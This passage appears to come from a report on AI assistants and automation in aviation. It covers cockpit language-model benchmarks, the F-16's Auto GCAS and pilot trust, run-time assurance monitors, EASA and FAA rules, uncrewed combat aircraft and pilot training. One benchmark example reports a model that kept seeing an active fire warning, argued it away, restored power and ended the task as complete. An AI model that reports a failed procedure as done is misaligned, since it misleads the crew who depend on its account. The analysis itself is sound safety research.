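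The study had no group without an assistant, so it can't show directly whether the language model made pilots less safe. The second scenario allows a rough comparison. Of the nine pilots who ignored the model, four succeeded and five crashed, while both pilots who used it crashed. If the model had made no difference, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance that both pilots who used it would be among the seven who crashed.

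The case against the model therefore rests on its advice. The flap setting it recommended was wrong for the aircraft and reduced performance when the aircraft could barely climb. Arnold and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "led directly to two crashes", but in their results that its advice contributed to them. The second description fits the evidence better, because other pilots crashed without the advice.

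### Recent models on emergency procedures

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 language models that are newer and more capable than Claude 3 Opus, which was released in 2024. The tests covered emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. The benchmark has 73 tasks, including engine fires, electrical faults and landing gear that won't extend. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, reading the instruments and setting the switches in a simulated cockpit while an imaginary captain flies.

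A run counts as successful only if the model meets every goal in the aircraft's handbook and never breaks a safety rule. A violation still counts if the model later corrects the switch. Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows the four best models and the weakest one.

| Model | Successful runs (%) | Tasks successful in all three runs (%) | Runs without a safety violation (%) |
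|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6 | 53.4 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4 | 42.5 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9 | 50.7 | 90.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0 | 41.1 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3 | 2.7 | 79.9 |

Across all 12 models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical results, such as getting the engine running again, but did not complete the procedure. A pilot could easily miss the missing steps because the main problem has gone away.

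For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps that the model omitted in one run were steps it carried out in another run of the same task. Testing an assistant once on each emergency would therefore give a poor idea of its reliability. If an assistant omits a step once in 20 runs, a team needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the omission.

In other failures, the model's reasoning sounded sensible but contradicted the handbook. When an engine is on fire, the Piper's handbook requires the pilot to open that engine's cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. Three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers studied closed it instead, to starve the fire of air. The advice in the MIT study was wrong in the same way, because it relied on general knowledge instead of the rule for the particular aircraft.

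Yuan and colleagues found that the better of the 12 models had a smaller advantage on the 20 tasks from scenarios where such reasoning was common than on the rest. Each ten-point rise in overall success went with a rise of about four points on those tasks and about 12 points on the others. Even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 40 per cent of its runs on those 20 tasks, compared with 80 per cent on 20 other tasks on which the weakest models had done equally badly.

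An electrical fire in the Cessna shows how one missed step can lead to others. The pilot has to cut off all electrical power, including the standby battery, before putting the fire out. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery connected, so the fire kept burning. It read the warning panel five more times, and the fire warning was on each time, but it reasoned that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the air vents, restored the power and ended the task. A captain looking at the same panel would have had good evidence that the procedure had not worked.

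Scores on aviation questions do not predict this performance well. Six of the models also answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions and got between 74 and 89 per cent right, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12 to 59 per cent. A developer who reports only a test score does not show whether the assistant can complete a whole procedure.

Yuan and colleagues gave the models no emergency procedures or checklist to consult, so the models had to answer from memory of the handbook. These figures are therefore not error rates for an assistant that searches manuals. A model given the right page should confuse one aircraft with another less often. A pilot who carries out the steps can also notice a mistake, but the benchmark did not include pilots, so it doesn't measure how often they would.

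### The Learjet trial

Stanford researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested a retrieval assistant in a real aircraft. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it running on an iPad. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing faults.

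Beach compares the assistant to an advanced version of Ctrl+F, the command that searches a document. The comparison fits only the search step. A retrieval assistant may also write text that is not in the manual, so the researchers worked to reduce false statements.

The team was still analysing the results in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal, and does not appear to have published them in a paper by late 2026. Beach quotes a member of the test team as saying the flights had helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The researchers have since built a version that speaks and can process images. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told CNN that the approach was promising but the industry still had a long way to go in hardening the technology.

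When the paper appears, the first thing to check is how the researchers ordered the flights, because a pilot who meets the same fault twice already knows the answer the second time. If each pilot instead flew one scenario with the assistant and a different one without it, half the pilots should have had the assistant first, and the researchers should have varied which scenario was flown with it.

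The size of the trial also limits what it can show about rare failures. Suppose 80 per cent of pilots would diagnose a fault correctly without help. With 24 flights of each kind, treated as separate groups, a study would reliably detect a decline only if the figure fell to about 40 per cent. Comparing each pilot's own results across the kinds of flight allows smaller declines to be detected, and differences in time or workload are easier to detect. The published descriptions do not mention any deliberately wrong answers, so the trial may reveal little about whether pilots check the assistant's answers.

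Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that Beacon AI tested its assistant, Murdock, with operational crews on five flights of US Air Force refuelling aircraft, totalling twenty hours, in August and September 2026. Murdock reads data from the aircraft and gives the crew information but does not control anything. The company's account does not describe it as a language model or mention any emergencies. Twenty hours of flying can show that the equipment works on board, but is unlikely to include the faults for which a crew would most need correct advice.

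### A plan for testing an assistant

A test team needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and what pilots do when it is. The team can measure the error rate without pilots by writing several hundred questions from the aircraft's manuals, asking each one many times in different words, and comparing every answer with the correct page. Some questions should concern the condition at the top of a procedure, and others a step that differs between aircraft variants.

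To answer the second question, the team needs a simulator and AI responses it has written in advance. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI output, and with none. In its latest use, 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried to be about patients in intensive care. They did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading, results that an average over all the cases would have hidden.

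An aircraft test could have 30 pilots each fly six different emergencies. In two, the pilot has the manual on a tablet with ordinary text search. In three, the assistant gives a correct answer, and in one it gives a wrong answer. The team would rotate the emergencies so that each condition uses every emergency equally often. It would warn pilots that the assistant can make mistakes, but not tell them when to expect one. The wrong answers should cover all four types of error in the earlier table, including a correct quotation from the manual for the wrong aircraft variant. With 30 wrong answers, the team could estimate how often pilots accept them overall, but it would need more pilots to compare the four types.

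| Measure | How to record it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the source page | From the warning until the correct page is open | Time with the text search |
| Errors caught | Planted errors that the pilot rejects before moving a control | Correct answers that the pilot rejects |
| Steps missed | Final switch positions compared with the handbook | Steps missed without the assistant |
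| Delay to the first action | From the failure to the first step that pilots must know by heart | The same delay without the assistant |
| Outcome | Whether the pilot controls the emergency and lands safely | Outcomes without the assistant |

The timer should run until the pilot has opened the source page, because an answer that arrives in five seconds saves little time if the pilot needs another minute to verify it. The delay before the pilot's first action also matters. If a Cessna's engine fails just after take-off, the pilot must establish the right gliding speed from memory, and an assistant that draws the pilot's eyes to a tablet could make a survivable failure worse.

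Planted errors will be much more common in the simulator than wrong answers are in use, so the team has to combine the two parts of the test. Let S₀ be the share of good outcomes without the assistant, Sᵣ the share when its answer is right, S_w the share when its answer is wrong, and e the real rate of wrong answers. The assistant improves the overall result if

(1 − e)·Sᵣ + e·S_w > S₀

When Sᵣ is larger than both of the others, this means

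e < (Sᵣ − S₀) / (Sᵣ − S_w)

Suppose pilots succeed 80 per cent of the time without the assistant, 86 per cent when it gives a right answer and 46 per cent when it gives a wrong one. The assistant raises their overall success rate only if fewer than 6 ÷ 40, or 15 per cent, of its answers are wrong. If a better display helped pilots catch more errors, so that they succeeded 66 per cent of the time with wrong answers, the limit on wrong answers would rise to 30 per cent.

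The team should calculate this separately for each kind of emergency. In AeroCopilotBench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93 per cent of runs with a failed alternator in the Piper but in 47 per cent of those with an electrical fire in the Cessna. An assistant could pass on the average of the two and still be dangerous in a fire. The formula also weights all bad outcomes equally, so an airline should reject an assistant that prevents many minor mistakes but occasionally causes a crash, even if it passes.

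Some flights could test another condition, in which the assistant searches the manual and opens the most relevant page but writes nothing. If pilots do as well with the page as with a written answer, the developer can leave out the writing step, where the assistant can invent or omit instructions.

After the last flight, the team must tell each pilot which answers were wrong and show them the correct pages. Otherwise a pilot may go home believing a false procedure for an aircraft they actually fly.

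## Making a system safe when the pilot has no time to check

Some aircraft systems have to act before a pilot could check anything. A fighter diving at a hillside may have only two seconds left in which it can still pull up, and its pilot may be unconscious. Engineers and regulators have to check such systems before the flight, and the pilot's main decision is whether to leave the system on.

### Pulling up at the last moment

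The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in F-16 fighters since 2014. The system follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. It is meant to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

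As the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes it, the system combines satellite navigation with a digital terrain map. It continually works out the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with the ground ahead. It intervenes only when any further delay would put the path into the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands control back to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre but doesn't have to do anything to start it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), an article sponsored by the manufacturer.

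Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons this did not work well enough: the systems gave false alarms, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and a disoriented pilot could respond wrongly.

False alarms are a worse problem for a system that takes the controls, because it interrupts the flying as well as the pilot's attention. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they find unnecessary takeovers a nuisance. Earlier designs used height above the ground as the trigger, which can't suit every dive. At 1,000 feet, an aircraft descending at 60 feet per second is nearly 17 seconds from the ground, and its pilot would resent a takeover. One descending at 600 feet per second is less than two seconds away and, by a rough calculation, needs 1,400 feet to pull out at five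 times gravity, so a trigger at 1,000 feet would be too late.

The Auto GCAS engineers therefore measured time in tests where pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers could then estimate the latest moment a pilot would want to recover and compare it with the last moment the aircraft could. The time between the two is called the nuisance budget. A recovery that starts within it avoids the ground without annoying the pilot. Lyons and colleagues report that the same timing rule suited every type of aircraft.

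The designers required the system to do no harm, not impede the mission, and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose a version that can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions annoys pilots so much that 40 per cent of them fly without it. It would then prevent about 59 per cent of collisions (0.98 × 0.6). A version that can prevent only 90 per cent, but that no pilot switches off, would save more aircraft.

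### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

The system, which engineers had worked on since at least 1983, met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the US Air Force had cleared for release in 2017. Joseph Lyons, the psychologist who led much of the research on the system, says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially disliked a technology that took full control of their aircraft.

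Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The main reason they trusted it was that it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it flew the same recovery they had learned to fly themselves. They also valued a cue on the head-up display, which projects information in front of the pilot's eyes. Two chevrons move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery and meet when the system is about to act. This lets the pilot see the takeover coming, even though there is no time to check the system's calculation.

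Ordinary squadrons provide better evidence of how most pilots came to trust the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
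| Share who had experienced a takeover | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Then it saved a foreign student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard, who lost consciousness in a hard turn while following his instructor. The Air Force released the cockpit recording, and AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes how clearly the recording shows what would have happened without the system. Lyons calls this save the tipping point and says the video became "kind of legendary" among pilots.

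Other things changed besides the save. Over the same period, the Air Force added the system to the training curriculum and told pilots to practise with a button that triggers a similar recovery, so more of them knew how the manoeuvre felt. Engineers were also preparing a fix for a new kind of nuisance takeover. The slides don't separate the effects of these changes. Fewer pilots also answered each year, and if those who doubted the system dropped out, trust would seem to rise more than it did.

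The number of saves is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than pilots may think. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, a company web page current in mid-2026, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) already gave the higher figure, so the total may not have risen since 2023. A count of saves also leaves out any failures. Even if the system had worked in all 12 emergencies, its true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The 98 per cent figure is a design estimate, based on past accidents that the system should have prevented. Trusting the system is reasonable, but pilots who do so because of the video are relying on the weaker part of the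 evidence.

High trust also brings risk. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before, although the system was designed on the assumption that they would fly as they always had. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and remained healthily sceptical, but also found that the chevrons might change how they flew. By the third year, squadrons were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a ground target and fires the aircraft's gun. This may well make strafing safer. But pilots were now using a cue meant to announce a rescue as a guide for flying, and someone should test whether they pull up later than they used to.

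AFRL says the system has been on F-35 fighters since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS guards against a pilot's mistakes. The same arrangement can guard against a learned system's mistakes, and engineers then call it run-time assurance. A simpler, separately verified system monitors the complex one and takes over when a safety limit is near. Hobbs and Li point out that the design is the same whether the complex part is a neural network or a human, since engineers can't fully verify either.

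Suppose a neural network flies an uncrewed aircraft that must never go below 1,000 feet. Engineers could build the protection as follows:

1. They write the limit as something the aircraft can measure, in this case an altitude of 1,000 feet.
2. They design a backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify completely. Here the aircraft levels its wings and pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 64 feet per second squared, or twice gravity.
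3. Before each of the network's commands reaches the controls, a monitor calculates how low the aircraft would go if the backup took over just after that command.
4. If the aircraft would stay above the limit, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, the monitor blocks the command and starts the backup.
6. The network gets control back only once the aircraft is well clear of the limit, so that the two don't keep swapping control.

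The height that the aircraft loses before it levels off depends on its rate of descent v, the delay t before the pull-up takes effect, and the upward acceleration a:

height lost = v·t + v² / 2a

If the aircraft is descending at 200 feet per second and the delay is one second, it loses 200 + 40,000 ÷ 128, or about 513 feet. If the engineers add 100 feet for altimeter errors, the monitor has to act at 1,613 feet. In a gentle descent of 20 feet per second, it can act as late as about 1,123 feet. The monitor therefore intervenes late, as Auto GCAS does, and needs no information about how the network chose its command.

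The protection depends on the accuracy of the figures that the engineers put into it. If ice on the wings halves the acceleration, the aircraft loses 825 feet in the steep descent and goes 212 feet below the limit. If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, the aircraft ends up 200 feet too low. A monitor that shares a faulty altimeter with the network is not an independent check, and neither is a crew that repeats a calculation with the same wrong weight.

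Limits can also conflict. A monitor that pulls the aircraft up to avoid the ground may steer it into another aircraft overhead, so engineers have to decide in advance which limit comes first. And if the monitor often has to override the network, the aircraft may stay safe but never finish its task.

More seriously, run-time assurance can stop a learned system from causing certain accidents, but it can't make the system's advice good, because many good decisions can't be written as a limit. Engineers can specify that an airliner must reach an airport with its reserve fuel intact, and a monitor can reject any airport that doesn't meet this requirement. But no similar rule identifies the best of the remaining airports. In the Hamburg experiment described earlier, Hanover would have met every limit on runway, weather and fuel.

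### What EASA and the FAA want to see

In a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024, EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official classifications.

| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | Picking out other aircraft in a camera image |
| 1B | The system supports a decision that a person makes | Ranking airports for a diversion |
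| 2A | The system decides and acts as directed, under a person's full oversight | Turning a controller's instruction into a heading while the pilot watches |
| 2B | The system and the person work on a shared problem, and each can take the initiative | Working out a new route with the crew and flying it |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person steps in when alerted | A cargo aircraft with an operator on the ground |
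| 3B | The system decides and acts without human oversight | The same aircraft with no operator |

The developer also has to state the conditions in which the system will work, and show that its training and test data cover them. EASA calls the process of showing that a model has learned properly "learning assurance". In its concept paper, EASA accepts that it may not be possible to explain a neural network completely, and allows a developer to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a run-time monitor.

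The paper treats explainability as two separate tasks. Developers, regulators and accident investigators need recordings detailed enough to work out why a system behaved as it did. Pilots need explanations during the flight. For each output, the developer should determine what explanation the pilot needs and provide one that is clear, valid and suited to the pilot's expertise and task. The explanation should help the pilot judge whether the output is appropriate. The pilot should be able to ask for more detail and see how reliable the output is. The system should also warn the pilot when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

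The most important objective for an emergency manoeuvre is that the explanation arrives when the pilot can use it. A pilot cannot use an explanation of a pull-up during the pull-up. The chevrons meet this objective because they appear before the manoeuvre, and a recording meets it for an investigator afterwards. A developer who tries to meet it with a paragraph of text on the screen would make the emergency worse.

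EASA turned much of this material into a formal rule proposal in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and models trained by supervised learning, in which engineers give the model examples with the right answers attached, or unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in data without those answers. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts final text, developers can use the material as a guide but can't count on it to get an aircraft approved.

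The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan of work that sets no requirements, and the FAA intended to revise it as experience grew. It proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm before moving on to others. It also distinguishes a learned system, whose parameters engineers freeze before approval, from a learning system, which keeps changing in service. The regulator can test a learned system in the form that will fly, but a learning system may have changed by the time a pilot flies with it.

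In the meantime, the FAA and other authorities deal with projects case by case. New Zealand, for example, reached an agreement with Merlin about the evidence for its language processing.

### Teammate or tool

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", whereas the FAA wants people to treat AI as a tool for which its designers and users remain responsible. The FAA's roadmap includes avoiding personification among its guiding principles.

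Hobbs and Li share the FAA's concern about personifying AI. They argue that describing AI as ethical, for example, creates unrealistic expectations, and that designers should aim for safe, trusted and ethical use of a system by people. They still write about "human-AI teams", although that term also personifies AI.

The choice of word could affect how pilots respond to faults. Hobbs and Li describe research on robot vacuum owners who named their machines, thought of them almost as pets and tolerated more odd behaviour from them. A pilot who made the same allowances for an autopilot would miss early signs of a failure. But naming the drones had no clear effect in the small study of fighter pilots described earlier, and the behaviour of vacuum owners at home is poor evidence of how trained crews would act.

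EASA could rename its Level 2 without changing any requirements, because it defines the level by who has authority and who oversees whom. "Tool" is the better word where responsibility is at issue, including in manuals and accident reports, because a court can't hold software to account. "Teaming" does less harm when it names a design problem, such as deciding when the system should interrupt and what it should show.

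### Certification instead of checking?

Many engineers would prefer to certify a system so thoroughly that nobody has to check it in flight. Pilots already rely on equipment this way. They don't recalculate what the autopilot does to hold an altitude, because a regulator has approved the autopilot. The decision rule given earlier leads to the same conclusion for a manoeuvre that has to start within seconds.

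Existing certification assumes that people wrote the software's rules. Under the usual software standard, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, then test that code. But in a neural network, every line of code may be correct while the learned parameters give a wrong answer, and engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters.

Testing alone can't show that a system is reliable enough. Hobbs and Li give the reliability required of civil avionics as about one catastrophic fault in a billion, which certification normally counts in flight hours. To show this by flying, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Engineers can show such reliability for ordinary systems by analysing the parts and combining the results, but they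 can't yet do this for a large neural network. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Much of the research on automated flying uses it, but Hobbs and Li say that regulators' early work concentrated on other kinds of learning, and the scope of EASA's 2025 proposal still reflects this.

Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely way to certify such controllers in the near term. A regulator would approve the monitor and the backup manoeuvre, which engineers can analyse with ordinary methods, and rely on them to keep the aircraft safe if the network makes an error. The standards body ASTM published the first recommendations for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and updated them in 2021.

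Certification can therefore replace the pilot's check where engineers can state the danger as a measurable limit and provide a manoeuvre that reliably avoids it. Ground collision meets both conditions. Pilots will still have to check advice about where to divert or what is wrong with an engine, because it does not meet them. The difficult cases are urgent decisions with no clear limit, such as which engine to shut down when the instruments disagree. A learned system that can't be certified for such a task should not perform it alone just because the pilot is short of time.

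Missile avoidance will test where this boundary lies. In February 2026, AIAA (2026) carried a report that Air Force test pilots had used AI on an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project to Auto GCAS. Both systems have to act within seconds, but a missile manoeuvres, unlike mapped terrain, and its designers try to keep its abilities secret. Engineers will therefore find it much harder to calculate the last moment at which the system can safely take over, and so to keep it from taking over too early.

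### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. It plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov. A pilot in another aircraft would give orders, and software on the uncrewed jet would work out how to follow them.

Hobbs and Li distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each action, and a person "on the loop", who gives guidance and watches. A fighter pilot with an uncrewed wingman is on the loop. The pilot has an aircraft to fly and can't approve every turn of another, so checking mostly means noticing when something looks wrong.

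This works well with ordinary automation. An autopilot follows rules that the pilot can learn, so a surprise usually means the autopilot has failed or the pilot has misunderstood it. But developers want learned software, which they call an agent, to find solutions a person would not think of. In a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, a test pilot who has flown with such software writes that its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". He found that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler.

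Surprise is a weaker sign of a fault when correct manoeuvres often surprise the pilot too. As an invented example, suppose one manoeuvre in 1,000 is faulty, and 90 per cent of faulty manoeuvres surprise the pilot. If an autopilot also surprises the pilot in one correct manoeuvre out of 1,000, about 47 per cent of surprises are faults. If an agent does so in one correct manoeuvre out of 20, the share is about 2 per cent. A pilot who stopped the agent at every surprise would intervene about 51 times in 1,000 manoeuvres, about 50 of them unnecessarily, while a pilot who learned to ignore surprises would fail to stop the one faulty manoeuvre.

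The test pilot describes the first time the shared autonomy software flew one of these aircraft. The agent had the simple task of holding an altitude and a speed inside an area on the map and choosing which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn. To reduce the risk of a collision, he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. An expert on the software was on call throughout, but pilots won't have one on call in combat.

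### The agent manual

He proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft using the same software. Existing manuals treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, and he fears that pilots who follow them will reject anything they don't understand. The Air Force already has manuals that cover a mission instead of an aircraft type, such as those for flight testing and evacuating casualties by air.

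The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops from inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a bombing mission than to the same support task in an area of another shape, though no pilot would expect this. Operators would compare the inputs they expect that day with those the agent has trained on. They would also express the risk as a probability instead of trusting their instincts, and consider how much attention they can spare. The manual would also make clear what the operator is responsible for when conditions change.

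He rejects some alternatives. Orders from senior leaders would bypass the people who know what is useful in combat. A line in each aircraft's manual telling pilots to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too general for this much detail.

Comparing the day's inputs with the training data makes sense here, as it does for a learned fuel prediction. The probabilities will be harder to provide because they have to come from many recorded runs of each task.

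His advice to judge surprises "on their merits" also assumes that the operator has time to judge. A manual could reduce the work by dividing surprises into two groups beforehand. In another of his examples, a corner of a patrol area closes and the agent cuts across instead of following the new edge. If the aircraft is inside the area, at a permitted altitude and far enough from everyone else, the operator can let it continue without knowing why and ask about the turn after landing. If it is heading out of the area or towards another aircraft, the operator should stop it at once, whatever the reason for the turn. Software can watch these limits better than a busy pilot can, so run-time monitors should enforce as many of them as possible, leaving the operator to judge whether the manoeuvre serves the mission.

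### Recent flights and the case for trust

Flight tests have moved quickly in 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A, one of the two uncrewed jets the Air Force has chosen, flew its first semi-autonomous mission in February with another company's software. In July, Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) described six F-16s in Florida modified to fly with autonomy software added to their ordinary electronics. A pilot on board commands the take-off and can override the software. Testing with a pilot on board is a good way to collect evidence, because the pilot can stop a bad manoeuvre and the team can record how often that happens.

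In August, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown the experimental X-62 into position to intercept a real T-38 jet, using the X-62's own sensor instead of simulated target data. The company's executive in charge said the test showed that its AI could do this "effectively and reliably", but one successful series of flights can't establish how often the AI would succeed.

In October, an F-22 pilot gave tactical orders in flight to the other chosen jet, the YFQ-44A, and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's account does not include how many orders the software misinterpreted or how often anyone had to step in, figures a fighter pilot would need before relying on the software.

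Air Force leaders mostly say that people will come to trust the aircraft as they enter service. After the F-22 flight, Air Force chief of staff General Ken Wilsbach said the service must "test often, learn fast". Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has gone further, saying "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He also expects simulations and exercises to build trust between operators and these aircraft, according to a summary published with *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026). *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) adds that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents.

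The Air Force shouldn't aim to make pilots comfortable with software that isn't ready. F-16 pilots became comfortable with Auto GCAS after engineers had removed most of its unnecessary takeovers and pilots had watched it work and tried the manoeuvre themselves. It also had only one task and performed it the same way every time. An agent that flies whole missions has many tasks, so pilots will need a separate track record for each. The Air Force should also show them recordings of the agent's failures as well as its successes.

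## Training pilots to check AI

Pilots need to learn how to check an AI system's answers and keep that skill through years in which the answers are nearly always right. Researchers have compared ways of introducing people to an AI system and measured which flying skills pilots keep under automation, but most advice on training pilots for AI has not been tested in this way. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with machines, found that studies often propose conceptual models without testing them in experiments, and that human-centred training has been little studied.

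### Five skills

"Check the answer" is too vague for an instructor to teach or grade. The table splits it into five skills that someone watching the crew can see or hear.

| Skill | What the pilot does | What the instructor observes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | Names the inputs the assistant uses and a case it handles badly | A correct answer before the flight, without notes |
| Estimating first | Works out a rough figure before looking at the assistant's | The figure, said before the answer appears |
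| Choosing an independent source | Compares the answer with something the assistant did not use | Which source the pilot opens or calls |
| Settling a disagreement in time | Sets a deadline, and a safe choice in case the question is still open then | The deadline, and whether the crew keeps to it |
| Rejecting advice aloud | Tells the other pilot what is wrong and what to do instead | The words, and the other pilot's reply |

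Telling pilots to check an AI's work is a poor substitute for having them practice it. In the student experiments described earlier, ordering students to verify had no clear effect, while teaching them about the two kinds of automation error reduced one kind. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias, even in experts. The two findings are compatible, since training can reduce a bias without removing it. An airline should therefore measure the effects of its training.

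### Learning a system's limits

A model card is a short document on what an AI system does, how it decides, and where it does well or badly. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared such a document with hands-on practice. The 60 participants were students and staff at a university, all with video game experience. Each flew a surveillance aircraft on a flat map for four rounds of four minutes, alongside a second aircraft that a computer agent controlled.

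The pair had to sort targets into neutral and hostile. They also had to identify the hostile targets' weapons, which meant flying within range and risking damage. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it was better suited to the dangerous work. Participants could leave the agent on automatic, set its priorities, or direct it to a particular point.

Twenty participants read a six-page model card before they started. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent, and the last 20 learned only how to give it commands.

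| | Model card | Practice round | Commands only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither introduction raised scores. Both led people to send the sturdier aircraft into danger sooner, though the third group began using the same tactic in later rounds. Participants with the model card steered the agent more directly and used its automatic mode less. Eight of them needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Participants who had practised were more willing to use the automatic mode, but they reported more effort and frustration and understood less about how the agent worked.

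The model card also made people cautious. Many who read it gave the agent all the dangerous work, so they scored a steady 1,300 or so but could not get the large bonus for finishing early.

The quiz differences could easily be due to chance. If every question offered two answers, as the published example did, guessing would score 1.5 on average, the same as the group without an introduction. One question depended on knowing that the agent favoured a quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more targets than the next fullest quarter. Only 45 per cent of the model-card readers answered it correctly, and most participants found the formulas too complex to use during play. A card for pilots should express a limit as something they can notice in flight, such as "If the weather report is more than 30 minutes old, listen to the airport's broadcast."

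Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation. This is sensible, but no group in the study received all three. The agent also followed fixed rules and never gave advice that a participant had to accept or reject. The experiment therefore shows how people learn what a system is good at, but not whether either method helps them catch its mistakes.

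Some of this learning happens outside courses. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an observational study of British air traffic controllers, found that controllers keep refining their judgment of where to trust a tool as they work, and that sharing this knowledge informally matters as much as formal training. Airlines could build on this kind of sharing by collecting pilots' reports of wrong AI answers and adding the confirmed ones to the model card. Otherwise, one vivid story about a failure may become more widely known than the system's actual record.

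### Asking questions that produce checkable answers

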